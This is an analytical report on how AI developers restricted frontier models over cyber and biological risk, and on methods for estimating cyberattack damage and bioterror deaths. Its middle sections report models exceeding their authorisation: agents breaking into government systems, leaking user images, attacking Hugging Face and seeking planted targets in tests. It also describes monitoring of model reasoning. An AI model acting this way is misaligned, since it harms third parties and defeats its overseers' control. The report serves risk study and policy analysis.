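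Anthropic's capability thresholds do little to explain this decision. *RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of the company's own account of its tests, reports that the model had probably crossed the lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, so Anthropic applied the matching safeguards. The model had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers new kinds of weapon, and Anthropic considered catastrophic risk low across all its threat models. A year earlier, the company had released Opus 4 to everyone after a similar finding on biology. Its policy has no formal threshold for cyberattacks, so Anthropic appears to have limited access based on a judgement made outside its thresholds.

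METR and the research group Epoch AI examined the model before its release and found that it rediscovered four of the five main insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, compared with two for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. But the model judged the quality of ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions. Both groups had very little time, so the result is a lower bound on the model's ability.

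According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches newsletter sharply critical of Anthropic, Amodei later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

Governments can also restrict models, and they haven't been more specific than developers about the harm. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. The department cited undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

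### GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026

OpenAI has published more about Astra than about any other model it has restricted. On 7 August, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, it announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra was at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* pointed out that this was a preliminary view and that Astra had not yet been rated Critical. Astra received that rating on 1 September.

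In between, OpenAI gathered more evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and during the test it found and used two zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws the software's makers didn't know about. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to get from an ordinary account to full control.

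These results leave little doubt about Astra's skill, but they don't quite show that it met the threshold as OpenAI wrote it. The first version of the Critical test requires working exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". The published examples come from browser software and one operating system. OpenAI may well have tested more, and it was right to choose the higher rating when in doubt, but outsiders can't confirm from these examples that Astra could exploit "many" such systems.

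OpenAI feared that attackers might use Astra and that the model might act without authorisation, but it did not estimate the probability or the damage. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release, then offered Astra broadly while keeping its most advanced security functions for a small group of testers. It planned to give other defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that these limits also stop some businesses and public agencies from finding their own weaknesses. It also had a commercial reason to widen access quickly, because it regards defensive security as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026).

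OpenAI justified the release with different evidence for each danger. For attackers, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That's a big improvement, but refusals alone aren't enough. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and 20 suspicious requests from one account would probably attract attention. OpenAI therefore supplements refusals with separate classifiers, later review of users' activity, and stricter rules for accounts it considers risky.

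To test whether Astra would misbehave by itself, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the attack on Hugging Face and planted tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never tried. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of tests, since zero attempts in 100 would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3%. OpenAI also added monitors that check Astra's reasoning and can stop a task, even though they sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

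### The instruction to halt

The framework's instruction to "halt further development" of a Critical model seems to require more than OpenAI did, because the company never stopped all work on Astra. The two-week pause after the Hugging Face incident covered only some of the model's training. On 7 August, OpenAI paused only the internal activities involving Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned run and a significant number of other jobs were still on hold, while smaller training and evaluations went ahead. It restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical rating.

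The purpose of the "cannot rule out" approach is to treat a suspected Critical model as if it were Critical. OpenAI therefore can't convincingly be defended on the grounds that Astra was only suspected of being Critical until September. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as something the framework required, but the framework requires a halt.

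A better defence is that the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and by mid-August it had specified many. It required stronger isolation for jobs that run model-written code, designed its networks so that one breach wouldn't be enough to reach the internet, and monitored every use of Astra with tools. It also expected staff to pause the activity behind a top-priority alert if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. These serious measures may have been sufficient. But the April 2025 framework contains no Critical standard to compare them with, so OpenAI was writing the standard while deciding that it had met it.

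### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI imposed its next restrictions in response to what its models had done. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the 11-day halt that began on 25 September was the company's second pause in three months. Le Recul, a French site that checks AI companies' promises, reports in *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026) that in the weeks before the halt, OpenAI's models had got into four Australian government systems, published 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users and created almost a million encoded links. Infocom traces the leaked images to an agent that reached a public chatbot during a training task.

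None of this comes close to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The incidents mattered because OpenAI's controls had failed again, two months after the Hugging Face incident, and more capable models were on the way. OpenAI later said that pausing had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had paused without knowing whether other developers held themselves to comparable standards. The pause may have been narrower than it sounded, though. Le Recul reports that four days after the pause began, OpenAI put online a new model that it rated Critical in cybersecurity.

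On 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had justified releasing the original Astra partly on the grounds that it respected such limits far better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

A capability threshold still matters here, but only indirectly. For a model this capable, OpenAI's framework suggests evidence that it follows instructions as one safeguard against misalignment. OpenAI could probably release a weak model that tended to go beyond its instructions, since it would only be a nuisance, but Astra can break into well-protected systems, so the same tendency becomes a reason not to release it.

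### Anthropic's delay, November 2026

On 30 November Amodei explained why Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next frontier model by six weeks, from November to January. No incident had prompted the delay. His two main reasons were that Anthropic wanted better protection for the model's weights and better methods for aligning the model with human values. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

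Anthropic announced two other limits at the same time. It paused the general release of new advanced models, and it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on later ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause evidently doesn't cover all releases, since Anthropic had updated its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. Tech Trenches describes it as a hold on some newer models until the classifiers that detect misuse improve. The waiting period exempts safety and security research, and Anthropic decides which research qualifies.

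Tech Trenches also points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so outsiders can't confirm that training was delayed. The newsletter does accept that something was delayed, because Anthropic had told investors of a delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement could have legal consequences. In the prospectus, the company said the delay was to protect the weights from theft, and it listed the possible cost of its safety measures as a business risk. Amodei presented the delay as part of a plan for the whole industry a month later.

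### How far the pattern holds

| Case | Feared actor | Immediate reason | Size or probability given for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Novice attacker | Could not rule out the weapons threshold | A comparison with COVID-19 |
| ChatGPT agent | Novice attacker | Precautionary High rating in biology | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Attackers using the model | Cyber capability, with no formal threshold | Catastrophic risk "low" |
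| GPT-6 Astra | Attackers and the model | Critical rating in cybersecurity | None |
| September pause | The model | Incidents during training and testing | None |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The model | Unreliable conduct in tests | None reported |
| Anthropic's delay | Thieves and the model | Higher standards before training | None |

In 2025 both companies worried mainly about people with bad intentions, and they could respond by filtering answers or choosing their customers. Their main worry has since shifted to what the models themselves might do. Choosing customers doesn't help if a model attacks another company's computers while still in training, which is why the restrictions of late 2026 fall so heavily on work inside the companies. As early as October 2025, Anthropic (2025) had published a trial assessment of the catastrophic risk from Opus 4's own misaligned actions, even though its policy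 didn't require one for that model.

A capability threshold directly explains three of the seven cases: Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Astra. It can't explain Anthropic's delay, because nobody can test a model's capabilities before training it.

The absence of an estimate is much more consistent. Anthropic describes how likely a disaster is in words rather than numbers. Its *System Card* (2026) for a later model, for example, gives Claude Fable 5's alignment risk as "very low". The closest exception is a sentence that Amodei wrote in September 2026, when he called on the whole industry to slow down. He was worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet, "potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage", as quoted in Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. The figure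 concerns future agents in general, and he gave no probability or calculation for it. Anthropic had used the same phrase three years earlier to define a catastrophe.

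## Economic damage: what is counted and how it is estimated

OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage does not specify which losses count. The choice can change the total several-fold, even when people agree about what happened. *Integrated infrastructure* (Kelly, Leverett and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical, well-resourced attack on the electricity network in the south and east of the UK that affects between 9 million and 13 million customers. According to ITRC, a British infrastructure research consortium, the losses to individual sectors come to between £11.6 billion and £85.5 billion, depending on the version of the attack. The same attack costs between £49 billion and £442 billion when measured as lost national output over the following five years.

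### The parts of a loss

Cyberattacks can destroy physical property, but they rarely do. In October and November 2026, attackers tampered with internet-connected refrigeration systems in supermarkets across Europe and set some as high as 50°C, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 10 Cyber-Attacks of 2026* (2026). The ruined food counts as destroyed property. Regaining control of the fridges counts as repair and response. After most cyberattacks, repair and response costs are for investigators, overtime for technical staff and new computers.

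The loss from interrupted business is the income a company misses while it can't operate normally. It's smaller than the missed sales, because the company also spends less on materials. If a carmaker doesn't sell a £60,000 car but also doesn't buy the £40,000 of parts for it, it loses the £20,000 that would have gone to wages, rent and profit. The parts maker's lost sale is a supply-chain loss. The carmaker's customers, such as a dealer with no cars to sell, can also suffer supply-chain losses.

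Lost output is the value of the goods and services a country would otherwise have produced. Economists usually measure it by gross domestic product (GDP). Lost output includes much of the same damage as interrupted business and supply-chain losses, but is measured for the whole country instead of for individual companies, so an estimate that adds all three counts some of the damage twice. GDP also doesn't subtract the property an attack destroys, and it counts the repair work as new output.

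Transfers move money without destroying wealth. When a hospital pays a $5 million ransom, the criminals gain what the hospital loses. If the criminals live abroad, the hospital's country has lost the money, but the world as a whole hasn't. The same is true of theft, including the record cryptocurrency heist from the exchange Binance that Infosecurity Magazine mentions in its review of 2026.

Economists normally leave transfers, such as theft, out of a total for economic damage, but California's SB 53 may include them. It counts lost property as well as damaged property, and stolen cryptocurrency is arguably lost property. An AI agent that stole $1.1 billion without human oversight, but destroyed nothing, might therefore have caused a catastrophe under California law.

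### Adding up losses after an event

The most direct way to estimate an attack's economic damage is to add up the losses after it ends. An analyst lists the organisations it hit, collects the losses they report, estimates the losses of those that report nothing, and removes transfers and double counting. Collecting the reports is the hardest step because victims and the firms that help them recover hold most of the data and have little reason to share it (Leiserson, 2025, *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*). Companies that do publish a figure differ on which costs they attribute to the attack, so the figures are hard to compare.

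The August 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) has an unusually well-documented damage estimate. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades attacks on a five-point scale, put the cost to the UK at about £1.9 billion. JLR's British plants stopped for around five weeks and lost production of about 5,000 vehicles a week. The centre valued this at roughly £108 million a week in fixed costs and missed profit, according to NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025). That is £21,600 per vehicle. Counting lost sales instead, at an assumed price of £60,000 per vehicle, would have given £300 million a week.

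Five weeks at £108 million a week comes to £540 million, less than a third of the total. The rest must come from the slow restart, the rebuilding of computer systems and the losses of other companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* explains that the centre's method includes all of these. The centre found that the attack had affected more than 5,000 organisations. The government's guarantee of a £1.5 billion loan to JLR shouldn't be counted, because a loan is a transfer that the company has to repay. By late October, JLR hadn't used any of it.

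Four to six people, led by two actuaries, worked full-time on the estimate for over a month, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre plans expansion in US* (2026). JLR was unable to comment, so the team relied on public data and interviews with its suppliers. The centre's own technical committee of five experts then reviewed and tested the result in a half-day workshop.

The centre gave a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion and warned that the cost could still go higher. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* reports that the range depends on whether the attack reached the systems that run the factories' machinery, and on when production would fully recover. The centre assumed a full recovery in January 2026, based on how long JLR had taken to restart after the first Covid-19 lockdown. The estimate is careful but early, and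 it was made without JLR's accounts. Leiserson notes that the centre still had to validate it.

Official statistics allow a rough check. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2025) reported that vehicle manufacturing fell by 28.6% in September, which took 0.17 percentage points off GDP for the month and 0.06 points off GDP for the quarter. The British economy produces roughly £3 trillion a year, so 0.17% of a month is about £425 million and 0.06% of a quarter is about £450 million. The loss in pounds is nearly the same, but the quarterly percentage is about a third of the monthly one because it is measured against three months of output.

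Both sums are also far below £1.9 billion. The official figures stop at the end of September and cover only the motor industry, where commercial vehicle makers were cutting production for other reasons. The Cyber Monitoring Centre also counted losses in other industries and into the new year, and it included the cost of repairs, which GDP doesn't subtract. So the two sources don't contradict each other, but the official figures confirm only part of the £1.9 billion.

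Parametrix, a company that insures businesses against cloud service failures, estimated that the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion. It published this figure five days after the outage, without waiting for companies to report their losses. *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) identified 124 of the 500 largest American firms as disrupted and applied Parametrix's own model of what an outage costs. The estimate excludes Microsoft, which was closely involved in the event, and the knock-on losses to everyone outside the Fortune 500. The worldwide cost was almost certainly higher, though the estimate for the large firms could be too high or too low because it comes from a model.

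Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates that the CrowdStrike outage cost the average affected Fortune 500 company $44 million, but airlines lost $143 million each and manufacturers only $6 million. Part of the reason is probably that a factory can make up lost production at the weekend, while an airline can't sell seats on flights it has already missed.

Insurers' payments are a poor substitute for any of these figures. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion, because large companies bear much of the risk themselves and buy policies with low limits. Two other firms estimated the insured loss at $300 million to $1 billion and $400 million to $1.5 billion, according to Fortune (2024). Using one of these sums as the total damage would understate it by a factor of about 4 to 18.

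Estimates of the damage from the 2017 NotPetya attack differ by a factor of nearly 12. The usual figure, about $10 billion, comes from the White House. An early estimate, made in 2017 by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the risk analysis firm Cyence, was $850 million, according to ITPro's *Cyber attacks could cost the global economy £40 billion*. Early estimates miss costs that companies haven't yet discovered or reported, which may explain much of the difference. But without a breakdown of the White House's figure, it's hard to know how much comes from timing and how much from what each estimate counts. The $10 billion figure is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate. On the lower estimate, NotPetya wouldn't reach even California's $1 billion threshold.

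### Tracing a stoppage through suppliers and customers

Companies' reports tend to miss losses several steps away from the attack. Economists can estimate these with input-output models, which use tables of what each industry buys from the others.

Suppose that carmakers buy 50p of parts for every £1 of cars they make, that parts makers buy 20p of steel for every £1 of parts, and that steelmakers, for simplicity, buy nothing. An attack stops £100 million of car production. The calculation then runs as follows:

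1. Parts makers lose £50 million of orders, which is half of £100 million.
2. Steelmakers lose £10 million, which is a fifth of £50 million.
3. Sales across the three industries fall by £160 million.
4. Each industry also saves what it would have spent on supplies, so carmakers lose £50 million, parts makers £40 million and steelmakers £10 million.

Lost output is £100 million, because the price of a car already includes its parts and steel. Adding up every company's lost sales would give £160 million, which is 60% too high.

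For a whole economy, economists put each industry's purchases per pound of output into a matrix, A. Total output, x, has to cover what industries buy from one another, Ax, and what final customers buy, d. So x = Ax + d, which gives x = (I − A)⁻¹d, where I is the identity matrix. This solution includes every round of purchases, however many steps from the original stoppage.

This version traces the loss back to suppliers. Tracing it forward to customers is harder, because a missing £5 component can hold up a £60,000 car. The estimate depends on whether the model assumes that customers need every input in fixed proportions, so that one missing part stops production, or that they can buy the part elsewhere, so that production barely changes. The basic tables also don't show how much stock companies hold. A model with fixed proportions and no stocks will usually overstate the damage from a short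 stoppage.

Computable general equilibrium models relax these assumptions by letting prices change and buyers switch suppliers. *Interconnected and resilient* (Osman et al., 2024) uses one to study AI-driven cyberattacks in global trade, and finds that they could damage GDP and supply chains in the world's largest economies. Researchers choose the size of the initial shock in this kind of model, so it can show how the damage spreads but not how much worse AI would make the attack.

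### Insurers' scenarios

Insurers need to know what an unprecedented attack might cost them, but past attacks give them little to go on. The American Academy of Actuaries points out that data are sparse, partly because victims sometimes hide attacks. Insurers therefore work from a hypothetical attack and calculate its consequences.

Modelers estimating the damage from a cyberattack first choose the target and the method, such as malware that spreads by itself, and decide how many companies the attack disables and for how long. Then they estimate the cost of the disruption for each kind of company. The inputs in a model from the insurer Beazley include the share of daily revenue lost, the gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the goods or services sold), fixed extra costs, and losses from dependence on other businesses. For example, a company with daily revenue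 of $10 million and a gross margin of 40% that loses 60% of its revenue for five days loses $12 million. If it also spends $3 million on repairs, its total loss is $15 million.

To estimate the cost to a country, modellers feed the disruption into a model of the whole economy. They compare GDP after the attack with what it would have been otherwise, and add up the gap over several years. Kelly and colleagues' larger totals, up to £442 billion, come from this last step.

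In the best-known scenario for a power grid, Lloyd's (2015) and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies imagined hackers cutting off electricity to 93 million people in 15 American states and Washington DC. In the milder version, the hackers disable 50 of almost 700 generators in the north-east, causing a blackout of about four days that costs $243 billion, according to Fortune (2015). If they disable twice as many generators, the cost rises to $1 trillion, about 6% of US GDP at the time.

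Roughly three-quarters of the $243 billion must be damage to equipment, effects outside the affected area, or losses after the power came back, all of which depend heavily on the modellers' assumptions. The entire US economy produced a little under $200 billion in four days in 2015, and the 93 million people affected were less than a third of the population, so the direct loss would have been around $60 billion even if every business in the area had produced nothing for four days. The scenario was meant as a stress test for insurers. Canadian Underwriter (2015) reports the scenario's finding that one attack could affect many insurers and many kinds of policy at once, which is useful for an insurer to know even if the attack is very unlikely.

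Lloyd's (2023) estimated a much larger total for a hypothetical attack on a major financial payments system: $3.5 trillion worldwide over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States. In *Counting the economic cost*, Lloyd's describes the $3.5 trillion as an average over three versions of the attack, the mildest costing $2.3 trillion and the worst $16 trillion. A simple average would be at least $6 trillion, so Lloyd's must have given far more weight to the mildest version, presumably because it is the most likely.

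Lloyd's also multiplied the loss by its probability to get an expected loss of $140 billion, which implies a probability of 4%. Including a probability makes the scenario more informative than most, but the probability is also its weakest part. Lloyd's modelling suggests that the mildest version could happen once in 30 years, which would mean a chance of almost 30% in any decade. That seems high for an event that isn't considered likely, according to The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*. It also fits poorly with Lloyd's description of the payments industry, in which most companies run their own software, keep sensitive data in separate systems and routinely deal with outages. Lloyd's acknowledges that it has few precedents for estimating either the cost or the frequency.

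Six years earlier, Lloyd's and Cyence estimated that a widespread cyberattack could cost up to $53 billion, according to ITPro. The 2023 figure is 66 times larger, but the two scenarios involve different attacks and methods, so the increase doesn't show that cyberattacks became 66 times more dangerous. The American Academy of Actuaries criticizes industry scenarios in general for differing in their methods, assumptions and what they include.

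| Estimate | Includes | Leaves out | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| JLR, £1.9 billion | Lost production, response, rebuilding, suppliers and dealers | Losses outside the UK | Public data and interviews |
| CrowdStrike, $5.4 billion | Direct losses of large US companies | Microsoft, other companies, knock-on losses | Model of outage costs |
| Power grid, $243 billion to $1 trillion | Immediate and knock-on losses | Any weighting for likelihood | Imagined attack |
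| Payments, $3.5 trillion | Disruption, recovery costs, lost productivity and consumer confidence | Likelihood, which Lloyd's adds separately | Average of three imagined attacks |

### A week's stoppage in a $30 trillion economy

The United States produces roughly $30 trillion a year, or about $577 billion a week. If an attack stops 30% of that output for one week, the gross loss is about $173 billion. But some of the missing work gets done later, as factories run extra shifts and customers place the orders they had put off. If this later work makes up 70% of the loss, the net loss is about $52 billion.

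If the threshold is $100 billion, the low end of "hundreds of billions", the attack is severe by the gross figure but not by the net one. OpenAI's framework doesn't specify which figure to use, so two people applying it in good faith could classify the same attack differently.

The net figure is the better measure of how much poorer the attack leaves a country, provided it includes the cost of catching up, such as overtime pay. Industries differ in how much lost output they can make up later. When a ransomware attack took the University of Mississippi Medical Center's systems offline for nine days in February 2026, the center cancelled outpatient operations and imaging appointments. A hospital can reschedule most of those, though some patients will be worse off for the wait. A restaurant that closes for nine days can't make up its lost sales in the same way, because its regulars won't come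 twice as often afterwards.

The recovery can also hide the damage in official statistics. After JLR's stoppage, the Bank of England expected the British economy to grow by 0.3% in the following quarter, according to RTÉ, and the Cyber Monitoring Centre expected a brief period of overproduction. An annual GDP figure would include both the fall in output and part of the rebound.

### What an attack would need to pass $100 billion

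No recorded cyberattack is known to have cost $100 billion. Even on the White House's estimate, NotPetya reached about a tenth of that. In the simple model above, the net loss is the week's output multiplied by the share that stops, the number of weeks, and the share that is never made up. There are several ways to get past $100 billion:

| Share of output stopped | Duration | Share made up later | Gross loss | Net loss |
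|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 week | 70% | $173 billion | $52 billion |
| 30% | 2 weeks | 70% | $346 billion | $104 billion |
| 60% | 1 week | 70% | $346 billion | $104 billion |
| 30% | 1 week | 40% | $173 billion | $104 billion |
| 5% | 6 weeks | 40% | $173 billion | $104 billion |

Past events have been either widespread or long-lasting, but not both. The CrowdStrike outage disrupted a quarter of the largest American companies, but engineers had a fix within hours and most companies recovered within days. The JLR attack stopped production for five weeks, but only at one manufacturer. It cost about $2.5 billion, at an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound, so it would take about 40 attacks of that size to reach $100 billion.

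The share of losses made up later depends largely on whether substitutes are available. If one card network fails, many shops can take cash or another card. Electricity is much harder to replace. In the 2015 scenario, disabling twice as many generators caused four times the damage, which suggests that losses climb steeply once spare capacity runs out. An attack is therefore most likely to cause $100 billion of damage if it disables something that most businesses need and can't get elsewhere, and prevents it from being restored.

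Governments already worry about attacks of this kind. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, has been preparing access to important systems. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Computer Weekly that an attack using this access would be in the Cyber Monitoring Centre's top category, with damage of more than £5 billion and tens of thousands of organisations affected. That £5 billion minimum is only about a fifteenth of $100 billion.

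### Whether AI changes the estimate

One argument that AI could make such losses possible is that it could do the work of skilled hackers. A criminal group has few of them, and they can take weeks to break into a large company. If a model can do the same work, the group could attack 40 manufacturers at once with little more effort than attacking one. Astra also found previously unknown flaws in Chrome's code, and one flaw in widely used software can expose many companies to the same attack. Both effects could let attackers hit more companies at once than the JLR attack did.

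AI could also make attacks last longer. After an ordinary attack, specialists clean the systems and restore them from backups. If 40 large companies needed those specialists in the same week, many would have to wait. AI agents could keep looking for a way back in while the engineers rebuilt, or attack the backups and the main systems together. The economy would then make up less of the lost output, because companies can't start catching up until their systems are safe to use.

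However, most of the evidence on recovery suggests smaller losses. Companies run different software, so a single flaw rarely affects all of them. On the day of the CrowdStrike outage, 700 of the roughly 6,000 technology companies that Parametrix monitors reported an interruption, compared with about 300 on a normal working day. Parametrix found that companies with cloud-based systems recovered faster than those that relied on physical computers. Even in the Lloyd's payments scenario, which assumes an extreme attack, the world economy recovers fully by the third year. Defenders can use AI too, to find flaws before attackers do and to speed up repairs.

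This reply is convincing for attacks like those of the past, where the attackers left or lost access and the victims could rebuild without further interference, but it is weaker for a long stoppage. Phil Wright of the accountancy firm Menzies told Computer Weekly that for smaller suppliers, an incident in proportion to their size "could be terminal". A bankrupt supplier can't work extra shifts to make up lost output, so the share of lost output that an economy recovers probably falls as a stoppage goes on. Two weeks of disruption could then cost well over twice as much as one.

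Amodei warned that a swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A takeover of the whole internet would certainly be broad. If it stopped 30% of American output and 70% of the lost output was made up later, the net loss would pass $100 billion after about two weeks and $200 billion after about four. His figure is therefore arithmetically plausible if the agents could keep control for that long, or if a shorter attack also did enough damage in other countries. He didn't estimate how long they could keep control, and past attacks offer little guidance because those attackers couldn't adapt to thousands of separate repair efforts at once.

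## Loss of life: estimating deaths from biological and chemical weapons

No terrorist has yet started an epidemic, so researchers can't add up past deaths the way they can add up costs after a cyberattack. Instead, they estimate expected deaths by multiplying four factors: the number of people with the intent, the share who try, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the deaths per success. Suppose that 1,000 people want to start an epidemic, 1% of them try each year, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and a success kills a million people. That gives 10 attempts and 0.01 successes a year, or 10,000 expected deaths a year. Errors in the same direction multiply, so if each factor is really twice as high, expected deaths are 16 times as high.

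### The links in the chain

Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), published by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, contains a detailed public calculation of this kind. It covers only individuals and very small groups who make an infectious virus, so it leaves out governments, chemical weapons and anthrax. Righetti starts with everyone who has the education and money to attempt an attack, and accounts for motive in a later step. He also splits success into whether the attackers make the virus, whether they get past practical obstacles and the police, and whether the virus spreads widely.

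The last column of the table shows a hypothetical future in which AI coaches would-be attackers. In that future, AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. It also helps them write attack plans that a panel of experts rates as satisfactory.

| Link | Group | Without the AI coach | With the AI coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money | Biologists with doctorates | 150,000 | 150,000 |
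| | Science graduates | 20 million | 20 million |
| | Others | 200 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus in a laboratory | Biologists with doctorates | 20% | 40% |
| | Science graduates | 1% | 11% |
| | Others | 0.1% | 1% |
| Could also get past obstacles and police | Biologists with doctorates | 67% | 67% |
| | Science graduates | 26% | 26% |
| | Others | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | Biologists with doctorates | 0.3 | 0.3 |
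| | Science graduates | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| | Others | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Attack becomes an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 | All | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths if it does | All | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

Righetti labels the third link as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but uses it as a success rate in his calculation.

For biologists with doctorates, 150,000 × 20% × 67% gives about 20,000 people who could carry out an attack. At 0.3 attempts per million people a year, the annual chance of an attack by this group is 0.6%. The other two groups raise the total to about 0.8%. One attack in five becomes an epidemic, so the annual chance of an epidemic is about 0.16%. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the expected toll is about 4,000 deaths a year.

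Righetti himself reports 0.15% and 2,000 deaths. His number of deaths is lower because it is the median of many simulations with randomly varied inputs, and a median is not affected by how bad the worst simulations are. His 90% range is 146 to 35,000 deaths a year.

Biologists with doctorates are less than 0.1% of the people in this calculation but account for about three-quarters of the chance of an attack. Help for novices matters mainly because there are so many of them. Righetti estimates that the AI coach increases the number of capable people elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises sevenfold, to about 1%, and estimated deaths rise to 14,000 a year. The risk rises less than the number of capable people because most of the people the coach makes capable are less likely than a trained biologist to attempt an attack.

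A model could affect most of the links. It could teach laboratory skills, help with planning, or help someone find a more dangerous virus. When Righetti includes that last kind of help, his estimate reaches about 50,000 expected deaths a year. A model could also affect motive indirectly, since people are more likely to attempt something they expect to work, so Righetti doubles the rate of attempts among science graduates and others. Without the doubling, his calculation gives an annual chance of about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. The doubling is plausible, but it accounts for a large part of the increase and no laboratory trial could test it.

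Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the calculation and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and their median estimate of deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. These figures are similar to Righetti's, but this is only mildly reassuring because the reviewers worked with his model and had seen his reasoning.

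### The record of attacks

Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its several attempts to make biological agents, including anthrax, failed. The cult gave up on them and turned to sarin. Its sarin attacks in Matsumoto and Tokyo killed 22 people in total.

In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory, who died before he could stand trial. If the FBI was right, the attacker was the kind of expert who accounts for most of Righetti's estimate in the scenario without stronger AI, and a chatbot could have taught him little about anthrax.

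Sarin isn't contagious, and anthrax very rarely spreads from person to person, so the death toll from either depends on how many people the attacker reaches. If an attack like the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway happened every year, it would add only 14 expected deaths a year. States have killed far more people with chemical weapons dropped from aircraft, as Iraq did in 1988 when it killed thousands of civilians at Halabja.

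Contagious diseases have no such limit. Righetti uses a figure of about 20 million excess deaths from COVID-19 over three years, and the 1918 influenza pandemic killed perhaps 50 million people. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* cites an estimate that smallpox killed five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520. These natural outbreaks are the best available guide to how many people a successful attack could kill, although an attacker might choose a virus because it is easy to make, not because it is deadly.

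The record is a much poorer guide to how often attacks will happen. If the true chance of an epidemic attack were 1% a year, there would still have been a 74% chance of no such attack in the past 30 years. At 0.15% a year, the chance would have been 96%. Thirty years without an attack is therefore weak evidence about which of Righetti's two estimates is closer to the truth.

Counting attempts instead of successful attacks provides slightly more data. Public records for 1993 to 2024 list 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents. From a database of case studies, the researcher Rose Hadshar concluded that about two science graduates might have switched to an agent that could cause an epidemic, and Righetti adopted her count. One missed case would raise that count by half, and many cases may be missing. Public sources list about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States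 this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that more than 10 people a year intended to use ricin, about 30 times that rate.

AI developers may now see attempts that never reach a public database. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reports that Anthropic has described several cases of scientific researchers using its models to develop biological weapons. If this description is right, the people involved were not novices. But a case could be anything from a series of suspicious questions to a finished weapon, so the number of cases alone is a poor measure of the danger.

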